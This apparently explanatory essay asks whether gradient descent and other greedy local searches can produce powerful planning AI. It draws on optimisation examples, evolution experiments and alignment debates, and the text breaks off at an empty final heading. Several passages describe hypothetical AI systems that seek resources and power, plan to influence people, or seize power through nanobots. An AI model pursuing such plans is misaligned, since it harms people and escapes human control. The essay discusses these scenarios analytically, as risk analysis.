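# Can Greedy Local Search Such as Gradient Descent Produce Powerful Optimisers?

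## What are greedy local search and the capabilities in dispute?

Developers train almost all modern neural networks with gradient descent. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and large networks have hundreds of billions of them. Developers start with arbitrary values, measure the network's error on some examples, and change each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network can translate, play Go or write software.

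Some writers on AI alignment (the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) have doubted that greedy local search can produce the planning and invention that the most consequential tasks would need. Each small change has to bring an immediate improvement, and they suspect that no series of such changes leads to those abilities. Others reply that a simple search can find a complex system, or that training at today's scale is no longer greedy local search. If the doubters were right, networks trained this way would stop improving before they reached the most dangerous and most useful abilities. Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish three properties of a search: being local, being greedy, and testing locally.

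### Three properties that can come apart

A search is local if it looks only at small changes to its current candidate. Booth (2026), in *Local Search Methods for Discrete Optimization*, illustrates this with the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The candidate is a complete tour of Providence, Boston, Hartford, New York and Washington, and the permitted change is to swap two consecutive cities. From a tour of length 1,099, the three available swaps give tours of length 991, 1,097 and 1,106. The search moves to the tour of length 991, tries the swaps available from there, reaches a tour of length 795, and stops because no swap shortens it further. This happens to be the shortest possible tour, but in general a local search can guarantee only a local optimum, which is a candidate that no permitted change improves.

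A search is greedy if it always takes the step that helps most now and never accepts a loss for a later gain. The tour-swapping search is both greedy and local, a combination usually called hill-climbing. (Climbing towards a high score and descending towards a low error differ only in sign.) But a greedy method need not be local. A driver could build a tour from scratch by always going to the nearest unvisited city. From Providence, that means Boston, Hartford, New York, Washington and then a leg of 357 home, for a total of 796. This method is greedy but isn't local search, because there is no complete tour to tweak until the end. Its tour is one longer than the shortest possible, because taking the short legs early leaves the 357 for last.

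Simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal, is a local search method that isn't strictly greedy. It considers one small random change at a time and always accepts an improvement. It accepts a change that makes things worse by an amount Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. The search is therefore close to random at first and close to greedy by the end. According to *Local Search Variants*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the method accepts a change that is worse by one unit about 90% of the time at a temperature of 10, 37% at 1, and 0.005% at 0.1.

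A search can sometimes reach a better solution by first accepting a worse one. In a scheduling problem from the same textbook's *Iterative Best Improvement*, the score is the number of constraints that a timetable of five deliveries violates. Greedy descent reduces the violations from three to one and then gets stuck, because no single change lowers the count further. A random change raises the count to two, another leaves it at two, and one more change brings it to zero.

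Best-of-many sampling, which draws many candidates independently at random and keeps the best, is not local search. No draw depends on the one before it, so there is no current candidate and no neighbourhood. The textbook's *Randomized Algorithms* classes a small random step as a local move and a random restart, in which the search discards its candidate and begins from a fresh one, as a global move. Every draw in best-of-many sampling is a restart, so it counts as a global move under this classification.

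The boundary between local and global search is less sharp than these cases suggest. Gasse (2025), in *Local Search on Vertex Coloring for Bipartite Graphs*, calls a search global if a single move could take it to any feasible solution. By this definition, an algorithm that decides separately whether to change each part of a candidate solution is global, even if nearly all its moves are small.

Local testing concerns how a search judges steps, not which steps it considers. A search tests locally if it judges each small change by trying it, without forecasting where a series of changes would lead. Simulated annealing tests locally even when it accepts a worse candidate, because it accepts at random, with some probability, and doesn't calculate whether the change will lead to something better later. A chess player who gives up a pawn to reach a better position six moves later is also making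 one small move, but isn't testing locally, because the player judges the move by forecasting where it will lead.

### Gradient descent and a curve with two valleys

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent goes the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

In symbols, θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss (a measure of the network's error) and η is the step size, or learning rate. The method goes back to an 1847 paper by Augustin-Louis Cauchy.

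One can picture the loss as a height over the space of all parameter settings, the loss landscape. With a single parameter x the landscape is just a curve. Take

L(x) = 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² + 32

This curve has two valleys, a better one at x = −2, where the loss is 0, and a worse one at x = 1, where the loss is 27. A ridge at x = 0, where the loss is 32, separates them. The slope at any point is 12x(x + 2)(x − 1). Suppose the search starts at x = 2, to the right of both valleys, with a step size of 0.005.

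| Step | x | Loss | Slope | New x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 2.00 − 0.005 × 96.0 = 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 34.3 | 33.4 | 1.52 − 0.005 × 33.4 = 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 30.0 | 19.2 | 1.35 − 0.005 × 19.2 = 1.26 |

The slope shrinks as x approaches 1. At x = 1 it is zero, so the update changes nothing and the search settles there with a loss of 27. There is a better valley further along in the same direction, but the loss would have to rise by five before the search could reach it, and steps this small never increase the loss.

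Changing the starting point or the step size can change the outcome. From x = −1, the same rule descends to the better valley. With η = 0.025, the first step from x = 2 passes over the shallow valley and the ridge to x = −0.4, and the search then settles at x = −2. How local gradient descent is therefore depends on how large its steps are relative to the features of the landscape. Cauchy also suggested going straight to the lowest point anywhere along the downhill direction. *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026), a set of lecture slides, calls this rule greedy. On this curve it would find x = −2 in one step. It is greedier than taking a small step, but much less local because it inspects an entire line.

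Local search can also get stuck on problems that don't involve smooth curves. In graph colouring, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, using as few colours as possible. Two colours are always enough for bipartite networks, but Gasse shows that local search on them can get stuck at arbitrarily bad colourings. Whether landscapes with billions of dimensions hold a search back in the same way is an empirical question that a one-parameter curve cannot settle.

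Small steps do come with a guarantee. If K is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, then

L(θ_new) ≤ L(θ_old) − η(1 − ηK/2) × ‖∇L(θ_old)‖²

so any step size below 2/K lowers the loss at every step until the gradient reaches zero. In this regime gradient descent never accepts a loss, and the word "greedy" fits it well.

Real training often leaves that regime. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, computed exact gradients over the full training set to eliminate sampling noise. They found that the sharpest curvature of the landscape hovers just above 2 divided by the step size, where the guarantee fails. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer stretches. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, models this behaviour. The parameters bounce from side to side across the steepest direction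 while their midpoint drifts slowly. If the curvature rises too far, the bounces grow and push the midpoint towards flatter ground, which makes them shrink again.

Gradient descent in practice is not strictly greedy, because its loss sometimes rises. But these rises are overshoots, and nothing in the update rule weighs a higher loss now against a lower loss later. For the dispute about planning, this is probably what matters. Step sizes planned in advance are different. *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* includes a run of 24 oversized steps that appears to be diverging, after which a single smaller step brings the search closer to the solution. Choosing such a sequence on purpose requires forecasting how the steps will combine.

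### Stochastic gradient descent, hill-climbing and natural selection

Computing the exact gradient requires running the network on every training example, which takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from one random example or a small batch. The update rule is otherwise the same. Because the estimate is noisy, an individual step may increase the loss on the full data, although steps reduce it on average. For this reason, *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) says SGD is not, strictly speaking, a descent method.

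Plain hill-climbing tries a tweak and keeps it if the result is better, without using gradients. Cotra, in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, treats SGD as an improved version of the same idea. With billions of parameters, there are too many possible tweaks to sample well at random, but the gradient lets the training program calculate the most helpful small tweak directly, as though it had tried every direction. SGD is still local search, even though it doesn't test individual tweaks, because the gradient only gives the immediate effect of a small change.

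In a simple case, the link between random mutation and gradient descent can be made exact. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) considers a single network whose parameters all receive small random mutations, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A mutation that lowers the loss is always kept, and one that raises it by Δ is kept with probability e^(−βΔ), which is the annealing rule with β as the inverse of temperature. As the mutations become very small, the network's path becomes that of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. When β is infinite, so that no mutation that raises the loss is kept, the path matches a variant of gradient descent that rescales the gradient to a fixed length. Mutation and testing can therefore follow the gradient without computing it, though each step may need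 many more trials. The equivalence does not extend to schemes with interacting populations or changes to the network's wiring, which are closer to natural selection.

Natural selection works on a population. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring, and the average traits of the next generation shift. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes this shift and the SGD update in one form:

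change in parameters = Mf + b + ξ

The term f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter or trait, M rescales movement in different directions, b represents biases such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In plain gradient descent, f is the gradient at a single point and M scales all directions equally. In natural selection, f is an average slope across the population and M is the matrix of variances and covariances of its members' traits. Selection cannot move a population in a direction in which its members do not vary, however large the benefit would be. Gradient descent, by contrast, can adjust any parameter whose slope is not zero.

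Frank presents the equation as a way of partitioning change that contains no empirical hypothesis. It shows that selection and SGD are related, but not whether they find equally good designs or do so equally efficiently.

### Pivotal acts and what they are said to require

Doubts about gradient descent are strongest when the task is what alignment writers call a pivotal act, an action large enough to decisively change humanity's position on AI risk. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes the website Arbital's definition, which covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and stresses that people should not use the term more loosely.

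The stock example of a pivotal act is building self-replicating nanoscale machines and using them only to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. The wiki entry *Pivotal act* lists this along with making progress on the full alignment problem faster than humans can. It excludes dramatic progress in proving theorems without explaining the results to humans, because it is unclear how anyone would get from there to a pivotal act. An AI could therefore be very good in one field without having the ability in dispute.

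A powerful optimiser, in the sense that matters here, is a system that can find and carry out effective plans for hard, unfamiliar goals. People who reason from pivotal acts tend to expect such a system to need five things:

- planning over long horizons, since a project of that size has a great many steps and most of them yield nothing until late;
- testing plans in a model before acting, because nobody gets a million practice attempts at melting the world's GPUs;
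- combining parts that are useless alone, as a lock is without a key;
- revising its own concepts, as chemists did when they gave up phlogiston and explained burning by oxygen;
- working in unfamiliar domains, for which training supplied no close examples.

This list comes from thinking about imagined tasks. Nobody has carried out a pivotal act, so nobody can check which of the listed abilities it requires, or how much of each. The abilities also overlap. For example, a system with a good enough model of the world might handle an unfamiliar domain largely by planning inside that model. All five also come in degrees, so two people can easily agree about what an AI system did but disagree about whether it has the ability.

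### Outer search and inner search

Cotra describes machine learning as a search over programs. One could find a program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every possible strategy, playing them all against each other and keeping the winner. When the programs are neural networks, gradient descent can do the same kind of search with far less computation. The training process that selects a system is the outer search. Its candidates are parameter settings, and "greedy" and "local" describe how gradient descent moves among them. The program it selects may also search. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program might run through its possible moves and the opponent's replies before choosing each move. This is inner search, meaning search or planning that the trained system itself carries out. Its candidates are moves or plans, and it happens whenever the system runs, including long after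 training has ended.

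## Why might greedy local search fall short?

Greedy local search may fall short when the outer search gets no feedback on partial progress. Suppose a lock has ten dials with ten digits each, which makes 10 billion settings. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, hill-climbing opens the lock in at most 90 turns, nine per dial. If the lock gives no sign until all ten digits are right, changing a single dial helps only from the 90 settings with exactly one wrong digit. From any other wrong setting, a search that moves only when a change helps cannot move.

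People who doubt that gradient descent could lead to a pivotal act suspect that a plan of that size is like the silent lock. Their argument can be reconstructed as follows:

1. A pivotal act needs a plan whose parts are worthless until the whole is in place.
2. Greedy local search keeps a small change only if it pays at once.
3. So greedy local search will not reach such a plan.
4. A system that can make such plans also consists of parts that are worthless until the whole is in place.
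5. So greedy local search will not reach such a system either.

The argument's two conclusions are that the search cannot do the task itself (line 3) and that it cannot produce anything that can (line 5). Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, but line 5 also requires line 4.

A little notation shows why. Let v(p) be the value of a plan p for one hard task. If v is zero for every partial plan, no small change to a partial plan improves it, and a greedy search over plans gets stuck. But the outer search moves among parameter settings θ, not plans, and it tries to raise an average:

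F(θ) = the average, over all training tasks, of the score that system θ earns

F can rise steadily while v stays flat for the hardest task, because a change to θ may help with easier tasks. A delay within the inner search also need not delay the outer search. For example, a pawn sacrifice may take six moves to produce an advantage, but a change to a chess network's parameters that makes it slightly better at judging such sacrifices gives it a slightly higher win rate immediately.

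### Rare plans and worthless parts

This argument draws on discussions from 2021 and 2022. In late 2021 MIRI hosted a series of written conversations in which Yudkowsky tried to persuade other researchers, including Richard Ngo, that any AI able to do very hard things would have to be a "consequentialist". Here the word means a system that predicts what its actions will lead to and chooses them to bring about particular results. It doesn't refer to the moral theory.

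*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Arnold, 2022) paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about what Ngo might have been missing. Wentworth imagines ranking every possible plan for curing cancer by how likely it is to work. Most plans fail. Most of those that might succeed involve consequentialists acquiring resources, usually in ways that are bad for people, because human values take far more information to specify than consequentialism does. People picture asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for 100 plans and finding half of them reasonable. Wentworth replies that the space of plans is exponentially large and that searching it is the hard part, whether or not the AI also carries out the plan.

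The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a computer that checked a billion plans per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

But rarity alone doesn't defeat a greedy search. The clicking lock has one correct setting in 10 billion, just like the silent one. What matters is whether a nearly right candidate scores better than a badly wrong one, and Wentworth's argument doesn't settle that. (Commenters disagreed about how far good feedback can make up for rarity.)

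The odds also depend on the form a plan takes. One commenter compared two ways of asking for a cancer cure. If the answer must be a chemical mixture to inject into a patient, a mixture containing nanobots that seize power would need an enormous number of coordinated pieces, and ordinary drugs would fill much more of the search space. If the answer is a computer program running on a server, the program needs considerable influence in the world to treat anybody, so seeking still more power is a much smaller step. Claims about "most plans" therefore don't automatically apply to a search through network parameters.

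Another commenter contrasted the oracle with evolution, which builds one piece at a time, tests each piece in reality, and uses the pieces to build further things. The oracle searches the space of plans by forecasting, without such tests. Local testing catches mistakes that a forecast would miss. But evolution cannot keep a piece that is useless now for the sake of what it might contribute later, whereas a good forecaster can.

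Even so, evolution has produced a lot of machinery whose parts are useless alone. Yudkowsky's *The Wonder of Evolution* describes how this can happen. Gene A is slightly useful alone, so it spreads through the population. Gene B is useful only alongside A, but since A is now everywhere, B spreads too. Evolution then adds A*, a version of A that depends on B, then gene C, which depends on A* and B, and then B*, a version of B that depends on A* and C. Removing any one piece now breaks the machinery, although every step was useful when it happened.

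Doubters have to show that no order of assembly, including orders in which parts change along the way, would have brought a benefit at every step. Showing that removing a part breaks the finished plan or planner is not enough. It is plausible that no such order exists for a single attempt at melting the world's GPUs, since a half-completed attempt brings no benefit. This is much less obvious for the ability to plan, because an AI system can use that ability on thousands of smaller problems first.

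### Plans that contain a reasoner

In the comments on Arnold's post, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, argued that nobody can write out a full plan in advance for a large and chaotic world. A biologist who tried would need a decision tree covering what to do after every possible result of every experiment. With three possible results per experiment and 20 experiments, the tree has about 3.5 billion endings. The biologist would also have to rethink their concepts in advance, because that is often the right response to a surprising result, and would have to do so even for results that never happen.

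A reasoner avoids this work because it can wait for the results before deciding what to do next. A plan that uses one can therefore include an instruction as short as "do some science and digest the actual results", which is why Soares says reasoners compress plans. So an oracle faced with a hard enough problem can respond in only four ways. It can report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of time or memory. It can propose a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold. Or it can ask for observations as they come in and return one action at a time, which makes the oracle itself the reasoner. The first two responses are useless, and with the other two, people still have to align a reasoner.

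Soares gave the example of chess, where an oracle cannot supply all the moves before the game because there are too many possible replies. Other commenters tested this by asking whether a superintelligent author could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. One suggested lines of play in which Carlsen's replies are almost forced. Another calculated that if each reply in a 40-move line is 98% predictable, the whole line goes as expected only about 45% of the time. Real openings are far less predictable. In one the commenter checked, the first six moves all draw the expected replies only about 20% of the time, and a typical game lasts about 30 moves. The person who had suggested forcing lines abandoned the idea.

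It remained unresolved whether a book could teach a beginner much better concepts. Soares agreed that a plan can be compressed to some degree without a full reasoner. He thought that enough high-speed trial and error might cure cancer, but he knew of no pivotal act that looked that easy.

If Soares is right, any search, greedy or not, should aim for a reasoner rather than a finished plan. The conclusion that greedy search cannot find the plan then matters very little, and the dispute comes down to line 4, the claim that a planner's parts are worthless until all of them are in place. Soares didn't endorse that claim. Asked where the first good reasoner would come from, Soares described a gradual process in which a system works through a great many toy environments and builds up "the deep structures of cognition". Soares called the details implausible and offered them only as an illustration.

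### Can small gains add up to a planner?

LessWrong user dxu extends Soares's point to what happens inside trained systems in *dxu's shortform*. As tasks get longer, the number of possible routes to the goal grows very quickly, and a short description of the desired outcome becomes the only practical way to choose among them. A reasoner turns that description into actions. On this view, goal-directed reasoners appear in trained systems where simpler rules are not enough. This is a reason to expect a reasoner inside any system that succeeds at long tasks, but it is not evidence that gradient descent will produce such a system.

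*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* claims that search processes use too much computation and memory for gradient descent to favour them, which could be used to support line 4. But a network might produce good plans without running an explicit search. Others draw the opposite conclusion from human history. They argue that evolution, a slow outer process, built minds that gain abilities much faster than evolution could add them, and that gradient descent will do the same. Pope disputes this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

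*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* records exchanges from November 2021 between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. When Shah asked for a concrete disaster scenario, Yudkowsky pointed to MuZero, a DeepMind program trained by gradient descent that learns a model of a game and uses it to search through possible moves. "Suppose something a lot like this scaled," he replied. His answer suggests he doesn't believe that gradient descent must fail, though he is sometimes taken to.

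In Yudkowsky's scenario, researchers train a larger relative of MuZero on video games, randomly generated puzzles, text and image prediction, and simple tasks with robots and webcams. Years of gameplay push its planning ability past a threshold. The puzzles and practical tasks do the same for its ability to combine what it knows, and the text gives it an implicit understanding of the people who wrote it. It then begins to make plans that involve influencing those people, much as its plans in *Super Mario Bros.* once took the enemies into account. Training rewards each of these tasks in its own right, and small, immediately useful improvements lead up to the thresholds.

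MuZero only partly tests what gradient descent can produce, because its designers wrote the look-ahead search by hand and used gradient descent to train the networks that guide it. A scaled-up MuZero could therefore be lethal even if gradient descent could never have produced planning on its own.

Yudkowsky was much more doubtful about language models in this conversation, which took place a year before the release of ChatGPT. To learn science by producing text that people like, a model would have to pick up the deep patterns of thought that generated scientific writing, and Yudkowsky didn't think there was "an incremental pathway there for gradient descent to follow". Humans had such a pathway, because mammals practised spatial reasoning, early hominids chipped flint handaxes, and humans play with building blocks, which all helped develop the skills behind engineering. A model that only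 reads text skips these stages. This argument is close to line 4, but it covers only one kind of network and one kind of training. Yudkowsky added that fairly small changes to the architecture might invalidate the prediction, and that a network the size of a galaxy "might find something, sure".

Shah disagreed, expecting that training on text would eventually reach the deep patterns, although probably not as quickly as a system like the scaled-up MuZero. Shah said it would be surprising if nobody could find a reasonably simple text-only method, such as training a model to imitate a person reasoning well. The two agreed about what success would require. Yudkowsky argued that a network must do some of the work of science internally to predict what scientists write, just as it must learn to multiply to predict text about multiplication. Shah accepted that such a network would form hypotheses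 and work backwards from goals.

Yudkowsky also raised the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network with random starting values may already contain a smaller network that is close to what the task needs. According to its strong form, training mostly finds and strengthens this smaller network. That would undermine the idea of a pathway, because gradient descent would not have to assemble a planner part by part, and it would matter much less whether the parts are useful alone. Neither Shah nor Yudkowsky was confident that the strong form was true. Shah thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, was evidence that training builds up successively more complicated machinery. Yudkowsky answered that 175 billion parameters can combine in so many ways that something close to GPT-3's abilities might have been there from the start.

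Shah expected heuristics (rules of thumb) to "get less and less shallow" gradually until they amount to what Yudkowsky calls consequentialist planning. A system might first learn which actions usually work, then learn to predict the immediate result of an action, and then to predict two steps ahead, with each addition improving its score. As Shah understood the disagreement, Yudkowsky expected a sharper change between a large collection of heuristics and real planning. But a sharp change in ability would not by itself show that line 4 is true. A planner could start to work rather suddenly after a long series of useful improvements, just as water heats up gradually before it boils.

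### Useful work without the danger

Some people find the supposed limits of AI systems encouraging. If greedy training could produce good scientific work but not long-range planning in the real world, researchers might get help with alignment from systems that could not take over. Ngo held a related hope, but based it on the nature of the tasks rather than the limits of gradient descent. In the comments on Arnold's post, Ngo asked how agentic the first AI able to do a given task would be, and noted that the answer might differ between winning at chess, curing cancer and taking over a country. Ngo argued that evolution selected humans very strongly for agency, so it would be surprising if a much less agentic system could not beat them at many intellectual tasks.

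Another comment gave an example of a hard task that doesn't need a planner. With enough computing power, one could simulate every arrangement of up to 100 atoms and pick the smallest that works as a logic gate. This exhaustive search tests each arrangement in a simulated box, so it doesn't select for influence over the outside world.

In the exchange recorded by Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky rejected the hope that gradient descent might be too weak to produce a dangerous AI but strong enough to produce one that could save the world. He argued that an AI that does better alignment research than humans is dangerous because of the power of the work, not because of some particular way of doing it. On this view, if gradient descent produced such an AI, gradient descent would have reached the point of doing "lethally dangerous work". He compared asking for a safely weak system that performs a world-saving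 task to asking for "nonwet water". He assumed nothing about whether gradient descent can produce such a powerful system.

Shah suggested that an AI assistant could give a neural network's internal parts names that humans understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or look for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky answered that "AI that helps with alignment" covers very different things. He said that an AI that helps with literature reviews is safe but far too weak, while one that could write the textbook of a future, mature science of alignment would be powerful enough to help but also to kill everyone. He placed Shah's proposals between these two, and said he had always expected people to try such things but didn't expect them to suffice. Shah thought they would reduce the risk significantly, and attributed the disagreement to their different views of how hard alignment is.

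The "nonwet water" reply is strongest when the useful work and the dangerous work need the same abilities. The atom search shows that some hard problems can be separated from the rest of the world, but alignment research may be harder to separate because it deals with planners and the people who build them. Neither side could measure how much the abilities overlap, and a general argument about the power of the work can't determine this.

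### Search and design

Gradient descent is a form of search, which the alignment researcher Alex Flint contrasts with design as a way to build complex systems. Engineers who design a system work out its parts and how they fit together, whereas engineers who use search specify a test and let a computer look for something that passes it. Flint considers search extremely powerful and has no objection to it where it is safe, but sees deep obstacles to using it safely to build a sophisticated AI system from end to end.

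A commenter replied that, for much of the history of AI, very clever people had tried to engineer sophisticated systems without search, and that this didn't go well until they turned to search on a very large scale. Flint largely agreed that this described the previous 20 years, but gave self-driving cars as an exception. Engineers had designed most of the algorithms in the cars of the time, and used search only for components of perception and parts of planning. Flint also liked AlphaZero, the game-playing program that preceded MuZero, as an example of combining engineering and search.

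Such combinations weaken the argument against greedy search in practice. Even if line 4 is true, and some part of a planner is worthless until the rest is in place, engineers can build that part themselves and use gradient descent to improve the other parts. MuZero's designers did this with its look-ahead search.

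## What do natural and artificial evolution show?

MuZero's designers wrote its look-ahead search by hand, but the human brain's ability to look ahead came from natural selection, which works through small mutations without any forecast of where a series of them will lead. This process produced brains that can plan years ahead, test ideas before acting on them, and replace old concepts with better ones.

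Natural selection makes and tests changes locally, and it has produced at least one species of powerful optimiser. This refutes the most sweeping doubt about such searches, that none can assemble a planner because a planner's parts are useless until all of them are in place. Either every stage of assembly brought some benefit, or the search got past the stages that didn't by some other means.

The proof has limits even before one tries to apply it to gradient descent. It shows only that evolution can reach human ability, so somebody who thinks a pivotal act needs much more than that can accept the proof and still doubt that local search could produce a system capable of one. It doesn't cover strictly greedy search, because populations carry many mutations that are neutral or mildly harmful. It is also weak evidence about how much search is needed. Life on Earth took roughly four billion years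 to produce humans, and even that may have been lucky. Anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where evolution produced planners, whether that happens on one living planet in ten or one in a trillion.

Researchers can run artificial evolution many times, changing one condition at a time, to find out what the results depend on, which nobody can do with the history of life.

### Complex machinery from rewarded steps

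In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied computer programs that copy themselves inside a system called Avida. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and copying errors occasionally change, insert or delete an instruction. Each new copy replaces one of the 3,600 programs in the population, so programs that copy themselves faster tend to take over. A program can get extra processing time, and so copy itself faster, by reading in strings of 32 binary digits and outputting the correct answer to a logic problem.

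The hardest of these problems is EQU, in which the program must output a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic operation in the instruction set is NAND ("not both"), and EQU takes at least five NANDs, along with instructions that move the data around. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. A program that gets 31 of the 32 digits right gets no reward, so EQU on its own resembles the silent lock.

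Programs could also earn rewards for eight easier logic functions. The reward doubled with each extra NAND that a function required, so the simplest multiplied a program's processing speed by 2 and EQU multiplied it by 32. The ancestor could perform none of the nine. Of its 50 instructions, 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. The researchers ran each population for about 16,000 times the ancestor's generation time and varied which functions earned a reward.

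| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The EQU-only populations failed even though they tried more genomes than the populations with all nine rewards, about 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of the ancestor's length. None of the eight simpler functions was individually essential, because each was missing from the immediate parent of at least one of the first EQU programs.

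The first EQU program in one population had 60 instructions, and the researchers found that blanking out any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 also contributed to simpler functions, and the last mutation changed just one instruction. Someone who saw only the finished program might have wrongly concluded that the 35 parts were worthless until they were all in place. Yudkowsky described the same process with genes A and B, but here the researchers had a complete record of every step.

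The record also contains steps that a strictly greedy search would have rejected. Of the 111 steps that led to EQU in this population, 45 increased fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 reduced it. Step 110 knocked out the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genome, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one step earlier in 3 of the 23 successful populations. A strictly greedy search would have missed the routes these three populations took, though it might have reached EQU by another.

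Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had made it too easy for EQU to evolve by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a fair defence of Darwin, but it matters for the dispute about AI that the experimenters chose the rewards. They could do so because they already knew that EQU is built from NANDs, and nobody has a comparable list of steps for a pivotal act.

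### How learning turns a spike into a slope

EQU-only populations failed because they got no reward for anything short of EQU. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) found a way around this kind of problem without extra rewards. They simulated organisms that each had a small neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible wirings brings any benefit, so a network with 19 connections right does no better than one with none right.

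Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 means that the connection is present, a 0 means that it is absent, and a ? leaves it to learning. During its life, an organism tries random settings for its undecided connections, and if it hits on the good network it stops there. Suppose that the genes have fixed some connections, all correctly, and have left q connections undecided. A single random trial succeeds with probability 2^(−q), and the chance of at least one success in N trials is

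1 − (1 − 2^(−q))^N

For an organism that gets 1,000 trials, this gives:

| Connections left to learning | Chance of finding the good network |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 5 | almost 100% |

Replacing a ? with the correct setting now improves an organism's prospects, so selection spreads the correct genes, even though a partly correct network still earns no reward. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, evolution with learning found the good network after producing far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, whereas evolution without learning never found it. The last few connections tended to stay undecided, because an organism can guess a few settings quickly and gains little from inheriting them.

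*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes the effect as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. The claim about worthless parts therefore holds only for organisms that cannot learn.

Biologists disagree about whether this simulation demonstrated the Baldwin effect, the process by which learned behaviour becomes inherited. Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that it showed only that selection easily favours the ability to learn. The dispute matters for biology but little for the question of search, since the organisms find the good network either way.

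A more important limit is that the organism still has to guess. Hinton and Nowlan calculate that a learning trial can be almost as useful to the search as producing and testing a whole new organism, while being much quicker and using fewer resources. But with 200 connections instead of 20, an organism that inherited half of them correctly would still face 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings for the rest, too many to try in any lifetime. Learning that could use partial feedback would do much better, but only on problems that provide it. Hinton and Nowlan also note that learning can't help unless the organism can already recognise the good network when it finds it.

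### When the score points the wrong way

Following a score can also lead a search away from the solution. Researchers call such problems deceptive. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and escaping requires pushing them together.

Researchers tested the idea by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. The robot senses the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal. In one version of the experiment, a network's score depended on the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the goal. One hard maze has dead ends that run close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one of them scores higher than a robot that has just started along the correct route.

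A second version ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. The novelty of a robot that finished at x was

ρ(x) = (1/k) × the sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours

where the neighbours are the finishing points of other robots in the current population and in an archive of past discoveries. A third version handed out scores at random. Apart from the scores, the evolutionary algorithm was the same each time.

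| Basis of the score | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs solved it | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not run |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal worked no better than rewarding networks at random. Even in the medium maze, it needed about three times as many evaluations as novelty search, an average of 56,334 compared with 18,274.

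Novelty search is still a local search. It makes new networks by altering earlier ones, without predicting where an alteration might lead, and it picks the highest-scoring networks to reproduce, just as the goal-directed version does. The goal-directed version therefore failed in the hard maze because of the choice of score. If Lehman and Stanley had measured the distance along the corridors, the score would have risen all the way to the goal, but measuring that distance requires already knowing the route.

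Novelty search stops helping when two outer walls of the maze are removed, as the last column of the table shows. A robot can then always finish somewhere new by wandering further into the empty space outside, which teaches it nothing about mazes. In a closed maze, it soon runs out of easy places to go and has to learn to get around walls. The definition of novelty also matters. When Lehman and Stanley treated two robots as similar if they finished equally far from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

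Most ambitious tasks are probably more like the open field, since there are endless new things to try that lead nowhere useful. But as in the maze, a large goal can be a bad guide to the steps that lead to it. Developers who use reinforcement learning have the same problem when they decide which intermediate steps to reward.

### Long climbs without traps

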